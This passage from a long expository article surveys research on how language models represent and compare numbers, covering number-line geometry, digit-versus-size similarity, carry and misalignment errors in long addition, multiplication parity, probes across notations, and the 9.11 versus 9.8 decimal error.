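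Cacioli attributes the jump to the format of the input, since most of the tokenizers use one more token for 10 than for 9. But Llama also has the jump, even though it receives 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each. Cacioli suggests that the extra character is enough to cause it, but a model that receives "100" as a single token has no direct access to the characters. The model is more likely to have learned the difference from how people use these numbers in text.

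The jump also affects answers slightly. All four models that could do the task, including Mistral, got at least 99.9 per cent of comparisons right, but they were more confident about pairs on opposite sides of a boundary than about equally distant pairs on the same side. In Llama, the only model in which Cacioli tested causation, a push across the boundary again had its main effect in early layers. Confidence, typically about 8, rose by 0.62 at layer 5 but changed by only 0.02 at layer 16. The push reduced confidence at layer 8, so a single direction doesn't have the same role throughout the model.

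### When 685 looks closer to 785 than 791 does

Models also treat numerals as strings of characters, as they must for the emergency number 911 or a postcode. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One was the edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters that someone must change, add or delete to turn one numeral into the other. The other was a distance based on ratios which, apart from a tiny correction for zero, comes to

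d = 1 − smaller number / larger number

For 785 and 685, the edit distance is 1 and d is 0.127. For 785 and 791, the edit distance is 2 and d is only 0.008.

Averaged over the models, the ratio measure alone explained about 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings, the edit distance alone 21 per cent, and the two together 73 per cent. The separate figures add up to more than the combined one because the measures overlap. For example, 7 and 700 differ in both size and length. Replacing the ratio measure with an evenly spaced distance reduced the combined figure to 57 per cent. In GPT-4o's ratings, the edit distance explained almost as much as the ratio measure (36 and 43 per cent), while in Llama-3.1-70B's it explained much less (11 and 78 per cent).

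Labelling the numbers as integers weakened the influence of spelling on the ratings but did not remove it. On average, edit distance alone explained 16 per cent of the variation with this label, compared with 31 per cent when the label was "string". Unfamiliar notation strengthened the influence of spelling. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 4, edit distance explained more of the variation in Llama-3.1-70B's ratings than the ratio measure did.

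They also trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. Readings from a probe for ratio distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. Some of the second correlation is unavoidable because the two distances overlap, so it is only moderate evidence that the model mixes them internally.

To test whether the mixture could affect a decision, Marjieh and colleagues described a laboratory that needs a compound at 785 parts per million but doesn't have it. The model has to choose between two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, by picking the one with the more similar concentration. In every question, the wrong tube shares all but the first digit with the target, and the right one shares only the first. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices, averaged over the two orders of presentation.

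| Model | Three-digit concentrations | Five-digit concentrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.86 | 47.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.38 | 19.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.41 |

These three models include the worst and the best of the six. GPT-4o almost never made the error, even though its similarity ratings depended heavily on spelling. An open-ended rating is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will answer when the question makes clear that size matters.

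The error rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, since Marjieh and colleagues built the questions to mislead a model that matches digits, and told the models to reply with only the concentration. Some of the choices were also fairly close. For a target of 999, for example, the rule for building questions allows tubes of 899 and 911, which are 100 and 88 away. Still, a person who relied on the first digit would not make this error, because the first digit leads to the right tube every time.

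### How often numbers appear in text

Efficient coding suggests that models compress large numbers because those numbers are rare in text. If so, models trained on text with more large numbers should compress them less. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, using four collections of training text and nine base models trained on them. They counted how often each whole number from 0 to 10,000 appeared in each collection and measured how steeply the counts fell as the numbers grew. They used principal component analysis to measure the spacing of each model's number line.

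The models' number lines tended to be less compressed where the counts fell less steeply. Models with less compressed lines were also better at choosing the larger of two numbers, which suggests that strong compression makes numerals harder to compare, even if it is efficient.

Awad and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, and it is weak even as correlational evidence because nine models trained on four collections provide only four independent values for the steepness of the counts. The collections may also differ in other relevant ways. For example, text with a lot of mathematics and data probably contains more large numbers, but it also contains more examples of comparing them. For a stronger test, researchers could train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often each number appears.

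Frequency alone can't explain why the numbers are ordered by size. In the March study, Cacioli also tested 26 nouns about as common as the 26 numbers, and their hidden states were arranged by meaning and hardly at all by frequency. A model must therefore learn size from the contexts in which numbers occur, though frequency may influence how finely it separates them. Wu and colleagues show mathematically that when numbers are weighted by frequency, neurons whose activity rises steadily with size distinguish them best. This prediction is only partly right, because the same models also have neurons whose response to size is bell-shaped.

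The evidence that frequency affects performance is older and better than the evidence that it affects geometry. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested models on counting lists of 1 to 100 items. Accuracy depended more on how common the correct number is in web text than on how large it is.

### Human-like distances without human-like comparison

The distance effect is the clearest match between people and models. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model given 8,192 examples chose the larger of two three-digit numerals 97 per cent of the time when one was half the other, but 68 per cent when they differed by a fifteenth. Its accuracy fell similarly, from 93 to 62 per cent, when it judged whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third number, even when the sum had as many digits as the third number.

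GPT-3 made few errors when comparing numbers, so Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, made the question less direct and measured its confidence in the right answer. Its confidence rose with the distance between the numbers and with the difference in size between animals. Letters of the alphabet showed no such effect, and months showed the reverse, with GPT-3 more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. This suggests that it didn't compare all ordered things on the same kind of internal line. Familiar sequences in text, such as February following January, may have influenced its answers about months.

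The size effect is less consistent. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared the hidden states of the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, comparing and calculating. In all four of their models, numbers further apart generally had less similar hidden states, and similarity also depended on their ratio. In BERT, an older model, larger neighbouring numbers were more alike than smaller ones, as the human size effect would suggest. In Qwen2.5-Math, this held for only some tasks, appearing in sentences about larger numbers but not in those about smaller ones. Hu and colleagues treat similarity as a substitute for response time. This is an assumption, because a model needs the same amount of computation to answer "8 or 9" as "1 or 9".

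In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli measured how much a number's hidden state varied across five sentences. Cacioli expected this variation to grow with the number, as it does in animals by many accounts, but it shrank. Along the main direction for size in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the variation was about a quarter as large for 1,000 as for 1. The hidden states of more frequent numbers tended to vary more (a correlation of about 0.84), perhaps because small numbers occur in more kinds of sentence.

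That growth is the wrong standard for a logarithmic line, where constant noise is enough to produce Weber's law. Cacioli measured variation in all directions, after removing the average effect of each sentence, and found that it fell by only about 6 per cent between 1 and 1,000 in Llama, which is close to constant. The drop along the size direction still departs from the human pattern. But differences between sentences are not noise in the usual sense. A model computes the same hidden state each time it receives the same sentence, whereas a person who sees the same dots twice may form different impressions of how many there are.

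Schooling is another difference between people and models. Schooled adults can space numerals evenly along a line, but models' hidden states still represent numbers on a strongly compressed scale, even though models are trained only on numerals and number words, along with a great deal of mathematics. The comparison is loose, because nobody tested how the models place numbers on a line, and a model with a compressed code might also space them evenly.

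The same distances can also serve different purposes. A slide rule spaces numbers logarithmically so that its user can multiply by adding lengths, and the spacing is unrelated to how well anyone can tell 8 from 9. Psychologists infer the mental number line in people from slow or mistaken comparisons, so by definition it affects comparison. In models, researchers measure the line directly and then have to find out whether anything depends on it. Llama got 99.9 per cent of plain numeral comparisons right in Cacioli's March study. A person relying only on an approximate sense of size would often confuse 100 with 105, so Llama must have been using more precise information, such as the digits. The version of Llama without instruction training had an equally clear geometry but scored 50 per cent on comparisons between different forms, because it could not follow the instructions.

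An intervention could test the similarity more directly. If a model compares numbers on a logarithmic line, the same shift of the hidden state along that line that makes it treat 50 as 60 should make it treat 500 as 600. Interventions so far have shown that shifting the hidden state can change an answer or the model's confidence in it, but not that the change follows this rule.

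## Where exact arithmetic goes wrong

By October 2026, language models had resolved some of Paul Erdős's conjectures and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) mentions these results but shows that small models get many products of two-digit numbers wrong. Much larger models also make mistakes, dropping carries in long sums when they have to answer without writing out the steps.

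A model writes a proof step by step and can refer back to the steps it has already written. It has no such steps when it answers a sum directly, yet a carry can travel from the last column to the first. For example, 44,444,444 + 55,555,555 is 99,999,999, but if the second number ends in 6 instead of 5, the sum is 100,000,000, so the model has to take account of all eight columns before it writes anything.

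### Shifted numbers and close carries

Bie and colleagues gave each model 10,000 sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Each sum added two numbers of the same length with random digits. The prompt asked for just the answer, but this restricted only the reply, so models that reason before replying may have done some working first. A reply counted as correct if the right sum appeared anywhere in it. Even with this lenient marking, most of the models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

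Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the errors. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues classed an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum in which one number was shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 per cent of the time.

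The other error is getting a close carry wrong. A close carry occurs when a column's total, including any carry it receives, is exactly 9 or 10. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry starts its answer with a 2. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway starts its answer with a 3.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors of these two kinds (%) | Usual shift when misaligned |
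|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to three | 87.9 | Three places |
| GPT-4o | Up to three | 77.5 | Three places |
| GPT-5 | Up to three | 62.9 | Either direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | 92.4 | One place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One | 60.4 | One place |
| Gemma 3 27B | One | 55.6 | One place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither of these two main kinds. Some models also wrote answers far longer than the correct sum, occasionally by thousands of digits.

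The usual shifts suggest that models lose their place by whole tokens. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, because its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and such numbers leave no shorter group at the end. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same pattern. Models with single-digit tokens did not show it, but they tended to misalign more often overall. Bie and colleagues therefore suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep its place, and that mixing tokens of different lengths reduces the benefit.

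Close carries behave more like separate risks. Suppose a model gets each one wrong with probability p, regardless of the others. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 of them. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p = 0.01, it gets the whole sum right with probability 0.99¹⁵, or 86 per cent.

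To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got through before its first carrying error. If a model errs at each close carry independently with probability p, it should get through exactly i of them with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts were often near this prediction, and nearest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, where the fewest columns remain to the right.

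When Gemini 2.5 Pro ran code, Python aligned the numbers and did the carrying, so the only mistakes left were in calling the tool or copying its result.

### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from August 2025, and none of the literature cited here repeats the 100-digit test on a model from late 2026. The closest evidence comes from Ni, whose scores combine 44 kinds of number task. On numbers longer than the usual range, GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer 40.2 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 50.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 got 65.2 per cent of the individual digits right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 62.0 per cent, so many of their wrong answers were partly correct.

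Reasoning helped most on tasks that required a procedure. With long numbers, Gemini 3 was 28.7 percentage points more accurate on these tasks at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, but 9.3 points more accurate on tasks about what a numeral stands for. This fits the idea that writing out the steps lets a model handle carries one at a time.

On shorter problems, some newer models do well even without writing out their working. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, got 90.6 per cent of multiplication problems right when it was shown ten solved examples and had to answer immediately. It got almost none right on problems that nested five to seven operations.

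A language model can contain an exact method for adding numbers of up to 30 digits and use it without written working, but ordinary training evidently doesn't produce one reliably. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote new neurons and attention heads directly into the weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models with the added parts got every test sum right in all ten sessions, at every length up to 30 digits, although the agent could run them only on sums of up to 12 digits. The original 1.5B model and a version that researchers had trained on the agent's practice material both became less accurate as the numbers grew.

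### A carry as a noisy estimate

Wen and colleagues propose an explanation for why models get some carries wrong and not others. They suggest that the model doesn't work out each carry as a whole number. Instead, it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down. For any column, the carry potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. This amounts to adding up everything to the right of the column and expressing it in units of that column. The correct carry is Φ rounded down.

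One of their examples is 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401. The digits to the right of the millions column are 672,825, 089,834 and 136,401, which add up to 899,060. Divided by a million, that gives a potential Φ of 0.899, so nothing carries into the millions column. The correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. Its millions digit is 9 instead of 8, as if Φ had reached 1.

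In the noisy quantisation model, the language model's estimate is Φ plus random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here Q(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve exceeds z. The first term is the chance that noise pulls the estimate below a whole number that Φ has passed, and the second is the chance that noise pushes it up to the next one. Errors should therefore be common when Φ is just above or just below a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two.

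Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The best-fitting curve had a noise level of σ ≈ 0.05 and explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. The table gives the percentage of wrong carries that the formula predicts for these values of σ.

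| Carry potential | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 34 | 43 | 47 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 20 | 34 |
| 1.50 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5 |

With three numbers, a potential of 1.02 leads to an error about a third of the time, while a potential of 1.50 almost never does. With five numbers, any column can produce an error.

The formula also fits the errors that Bie and colleagues found in much larger models. If the next column adds up to 9, the potential is between 0.9 and 1.0, and if it adds up to 10, between 1.0 and 1.1, so close carries are those within 0.1 of the threshold. With σ = 0.05 and evenly spread potentials, about 98 per cent of wrong carries should fall in this range, which would explain why close carries went wrong so much more often than others. But the formula also implies that a potential of 0.99 causes many more errors than one of 0.91, so a single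 p for all close carries can only be an average.

An intervention supports the idea that Qwen3-4B's digits depend on something like this potential. The researchers pushed the model's final hidden state towards a lower carry. A push of about 0.1 (in the units of their steering method) changed a wrong 5 with a potential of 1.96 to the correct 4, while a correct 5 with a potential of 2.36 changed only after a push of about 0.5.

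They also used the theory to correct answers. One probe read the last digit of each column's sum from the hidden state, and another read the carry potential. If the digit the model was about to write didn't fit both readings, with a tolerance of 0.1 on the potential, they replaced it. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. The method corrected 30 per cent of the wrong digits and left 98 per cent of the right ones unchanged.

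The improvement is too small to make the model a dependable calculator. Even at the best tolerance, only 33 per cent of whole sums were right, roughly as expected if each of ten digits is right 90 per cent of the time. The improvement is also only modest evidence for the theory, because replacing each digit with the output of a probe trained to predict the correct one worked nearly as well (89.1 per cent). A further test, which used a stricter version of the method, is more informative. Supplying the true carries raised accuracy from 86.7 to 96.0 per cent, while supplying the true column sums raised it only to 90.5, so for Qwen3-4B, at least, most of the difficulty is in the carries.

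### Multiplication

Long multiplication ends with an addition, so models can make the same errors there, even when they write out their steps. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79 step by step. The model correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but then gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898.

Bolton and colleagues tested whether noisy quantisation explains such errors when models answer directly. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. The noisy-quantisation formula did not fit the results. For Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, the best-fitting curve had σ = 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates worse than a flat line would.

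The researchers suspect that multiplication mixes too many steps for the pattern to hold. Carry potentials also cover a much wider range than in addition. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains 81 + 81 = 162, plus 8 carried from the units, which makes 170, so the potential for the next column is 17. When adding three numbers, the potential is always below 3. Carrying still made multiplication harder. Accuracy fell as the number of carries increased, except among the largest products, where too few problems had no carries to allow a comparison.

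Of the 3,542 wrong digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote in the tens column, 92.7 per cent had the same parity as the correct digit, meaning that both were odd or both even. Only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity, so random errors would match 44 per cent of the time. When the model multiplied two three-digit numbers, it got only 26.5 per cent of the answers right, but even then 91 per cent of its wrong hundreds digits had the correct parity.

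Periodic codes are a plausible explanation. On a circle with period 2, odd and even numbers are half a turn apart, so parity may survive noise large enough to confuse 4 with 6 on a circle with period 10. But Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models, and the table shows that the effect may be limited to one model family.

| Model | Products right (%) | Wrong tens digits with the correct parity (%) |
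|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0 | 45.2 |

Gemma and Llama were at chance on parity, perhaps because they got so many products wrong that they were close to guessing. Tokenization alone doesn't explain why Qwen did better, because Gemma's tokenizer also splits numbers into single digits. Better parity didn't go with better multiplication either, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right than the larger one but did worse on parity.

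Unlike in the lower columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits in the ten thousands and hundred thousands columns (64 and 85 per cent) were off by one, as in addition. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average, so the model usually estimated the size of a product well even when it couldn't calculate it exactly.

### One procedure or many rules?

The Clock algorithm describes addition in GPT-J as a single procedure, in which the model turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the same model, along with Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They argue that models instead combine many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

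The researchers used short problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number is a single token for the models tested. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each middle and late feed-forward layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on an operation. One neuron, for example, is most active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. Others respond when the first number is even or when a number falls within a certain range. The researchers compiled a list of such rules by inspecting the neurons, and 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation fitted at least one rule.

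Each rule adds a little to the score of the right answer, and the model writes the number with the highest total. No single rule is enough to give the answer. In 226 − 68 = 158, a neuron that raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. If another raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would remain, and further rules would have to separate these.

Switching off the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on problems where that rule applied from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. It did not fall further on the problems where the rule applied because other rules still supported the right answer, and because neurons did not always respond when their rule applied.

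Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. Contrary to their expectation, the model had more rules for the problems it got wrong, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. On this account, errors come more from that weaker support than from a skipped step.

The evidence for separate rules is good, but it doesn't exclude an underlying procedure. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those that should activate it under that rule. Passing this test shows that a neuron's behaviour is easy to describe, but so is the behaviour of neurons that take part in a rotation, such as the two in Llama that record only whether a sum is odd or even.

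About 45 per cent of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were unique to it, so a model that adds well may not multiply well. This fits the finding that the helix explained GPT-J's addition better than its multiplication. Neither the neuron account nor the helix account covers long sums, because both come from problems with single-token answers. Misaligned numbers and long chains of carries arise only when a model has to coordinate several tokens.

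### How large the errors are

A wrong digit does more or less harm depending on its position. The first two answers in the table came from models, and the other three are constructed examples of errors described above.

| Error | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Relative error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False carry in a long sum | 1,315,288,899,060 | 1,315,289,000,060 | 0.000008 |
| Wrong tens digit in 62 × 79 | 4,898 | 4,858 | 0.8 |
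| Missed carry in 11 + 19 | 30 | 20 | 33 |
| Misalignment, right number of digits | 679,011 | 567,900 | 16 |
| Misalignment, one digit too many | 679,011 | 5,679,006 | 736 |

A wrong carry in a very long sum usually has little effect on the size of the result. If the first error is equally likely to occur in any column of a 75-digit sum, it has only a 4 per cent chance of falling in the first three digits. In a three-digit sum, every error falls in those digits, although a model also has far fewer chances to make one.

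Misalignment usually makes the leading digits wrong, because the answer follows the shifted sum from its first digit. An answer with the right number of digits may still look plausible. If a model adds two numbers of about equal size but shifts the first one place to the left, the result is about 45 per cent too small when it keeps the right number of digits, and about five and a half times the correct sum when it gains a digit.

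Errors of a factor of ten must have been rare in Qwen3.5-2B's multiplication. An answer ten times too small has a relative error of 90 per cent, and one ten times too large has an error of 900 per cent. The wrong answers had an average relative error of 1.1 per cent, so no more than about 1.2 per cent of them can have been that far off.

A model can get every digit of an answer right but still get the sign wrong. Ni notes that models often omit the minus sign when they subtract a larger number from a smaller one. A patient's 3 kg weight loss would then be reported as a gain.

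Some current models also give totals that are hundreds too low. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a sequence, which amounts to repeatedly adding 1. Nearly every model counted accurately up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, with Claude Fable 5 at 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 89. Across the 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, reasoning did not change the median limit. Dai and Fan's explanation is that identical items give a model nothing to attach a running total to.

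Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong counts, 32 of which were exactly 100 too low. The same error was common when the model wrote its answers in words or with spaces between the digits, so it doesn't come from writing the final numeral. It could still come from the reasoning before the answer. The last digit stayed correct throughout, so checking it would not reveal the error.

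## Comparing quantities across notations and units

A model can read every digit of two quantities correctly and still pick the wrong one as larger, because size also depends on notation and units. For example, 5.7 × 10² is within 2 per cent of 580, although 5.7 alone is much smaller. The decimal 9.11 is smaller than 9.8, although 11 is larger than 8, and 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m, although 110 is about 90 times 1.2.

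### 5.7 × 10² or 580?

Yuchi and colleagues built 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and rewrote one number in each pair in scientific notation. The models made no errors when comparing numbers in the same notation. When the notations differed, the stated answers of the seven small open models were far less accurate than the probes, as described earlier. GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model that answers without reasoning first, got 94.2 per cent right, and GPT-4.1-mini got 92.1 per cent.

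The lowest scores come from models that hardly compared the numbers. The prompt contained one worked example, and Llama-2-7B always chose the position, first or second, that held the right answer in that example. When the researchers swapped the example's two numbers, the model switched positions. Mistral-7B and one of the DeepSeek models did the same less consistently. All the models improved when the prompt had up to five examples, with the right answer alternating between positions.

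Pairs of numbers that differed by less than about 7 per cent, such as 570 and 580, remained hard. The small models were near chance on these pairs even with five examples, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75 to 85 per cent of them right.

Close pairs are also a problem for probes that read each number separately. Mistral-7B's probe had a median error of 2.3 per cent on the artificial questions, which can turn 570 into 583 and so make 5.7 × 10² appear larger than 580. The 19 per cent error on scientific papers can turn 570 into about 680. Across the models, comparisons based on separate readings got worse once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and were no better than chance within about 15 per cent.

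The researchers trained a second kind of probe to read the result of the comparison from the hidden state at the end of the question. It generally did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven models. The hidden states of those four seem to contain the result as well as the rough sizes of the two quantities.

### Does the model know the answer?

Yuchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the 8,000 labelled pairs they had used to train the probes. In a second version, they trained each model together with a probe and penalised the model for the probe's errors as well as its own. The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons.

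| Model | Stated answer | Probe | Stated answer after fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
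| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |

Fine-tuning the models on the same pairs as the probes raised the average accuracy of their stated answers from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent. The probes averaged 96.4 per cent, so the gap shrank from 39 percentage points to 5. Much of the original gap therefore came from a lack of practice at this kind of question. The results don't show whether fine-tuning taught the models to report a comparison they were already making or to make the comparison itself.

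Training with a probe raised the average further, to 94.8 per cent. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers, but the effect varied between models. Llama-2-7B got two more of the 1,600 test questions right, while Llama-3.1-8B got ten fewer. Penalising the probe's errors also trains the model on the right answer a second time, so the improvement may come from this extra training rather than from a better internal representation of size.

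Another result makes it harder to treat a probe's accuracy as evidence of what a model knows. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both notations together predicted the logarithms of the numbers almost perfectly (R² above 0.998). When the researchers trained a probe on one notation and tested it on the other, R² was only 0.56 in one direction and 0.34 in the other. If the model stored size in the same form for both notations, these probes would probably transfer better. The probe trained on both may have learned a separate way to read each notation, although a probe trained on a single notation can also learn shortcuts that work only for that notation. The researchers also did not test by intervention whether the model's answers depended on what the probes read.

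Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) made that check in a similar case in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of Go boards. With 50 or more stones, the model never gave the right number, yet a probe that tested each position for a stone still found them all, even on boards with 120. When they masked the internal representations of one to five stones, the model's answer fell by exactly that number. The model therefore used the information the probe read, at least on boards with up to 49 stones, the only ones they tested this way.

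However, the probe detected individual stones and the researchers added them up, so its success doesn't show that the model represented the total. Better evidence comes from a task in which the model judged whether a board with 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a list had characters. It was right more than 70 per cent of the time over most of that range, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so it could apparently use some quantities that it couldn't name.

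Such results suggest that training can close much of the gap, which is encouraging for developers, but they give users no reason to trust a stated answer. Writing both numbers in the same notation before asking is safer, since the models made no errors on such pairs.

### 9.11 or 9.8?

The best-known comparison error is ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Ni attributes it to tokenization. A tokenizer that groups digits splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the error occurs because the model compares the last tokens, and 11 is larger than 9.

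This can't be the whole explanation, because models that read single digits make the same mistake. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a reply from one such model, Qwen2.5-7B. In its written reasoning, the model compared the whole-number parts of 9.11 and 9.8, then ranked .11 above .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Writing out the steps didn't help because one of them applied the wrong rule. Children make the same error, known as "longer is larger".

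In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a smaller model from a related family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, avoided this error when comparing 8.11 with 8.9. It first rewrote 0.9 as 0.90, which gave both decimals the same number of digits, so comparing 11 with 90 as whole numbers gives the right answer.

Another explanation is that the model treats the numerals as software versions, sections of a manual or dates, all of which put 9.11 after 9.8. Such sequences are common in text, and asking only which is "bigger" doesn't rule them out. This is plausible, but if it were right, the model should make errors on most pairs of this form, not just on 9.8 and 9.11.

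The layout of the prompt also affects which number a model picks as larger. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger in three layouts. The model always chose 9.11 when the question followed "Q:" and the answer had to follow "A:". It chose 9.11 95 per cent of the time in its own chat layout, and never when the prompt was a plain question followed by "Answer:". Sandoval ran each layout 1,000 times, but at a setting that makes the model pick its most probable token every time, so the repetitions add almost no evidence beyond a single run.

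To find where the model processes the two layouts differently, Sandoval copied parts of its computation from the plain layout into the question-and-answer one. Copying a whole layer produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 made the model choose 9.8, and copying it in the opposite direction made the model choose 9.11. Copying the attention output of layer 9 or layer 11 didn't correct the error. This is good evidence that attention at layer 10 passes on the difference between the layouts for this question, but it doesn't explain why the question-and-answer layout leads the model to treat 9.11 as larger.

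Sandoval also tried four other pairs in which the longer decimal is smaller. The model compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25 correctly in both layouts. It made the same error on 10.9 and 10.11, but the swap at layer 10 didn't correct it. If the model only compared the digits after the point as whole numbers, it would have got all five pairs wrong, so something about the particular numbers must also matter. The familiar date 9/11 might explain the first failure but is unlikely to explain the one with 10.11, and five pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

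The paper's most striking claim needs independent confirmation. Sandoval reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered attention heads in layer 10 are enough for the repair, while no combination of odd-numbered heads works, and concludes that even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers. But the numbering of heads is largely arbitrary, since a developer could reorder many of them without changing what the model does. The paper is also inconsistent about which layout works, since one appendix lists the question-and-answer layout. Another appendix compares six models on ten runs each, but gives error rates such as 25 and 85 per cent, which ten runs can't produce. The comparison is therefore of little help in deciding how much the tokenizer matters.

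Later models usually compare decimals correctly, but may then treat version numbers as decimals too. In tests with 16x Eval, a model evaluation tool, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 compared the decimals correctly. When asked which *version* is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and gave a mathematical explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also confused versions with decimals.

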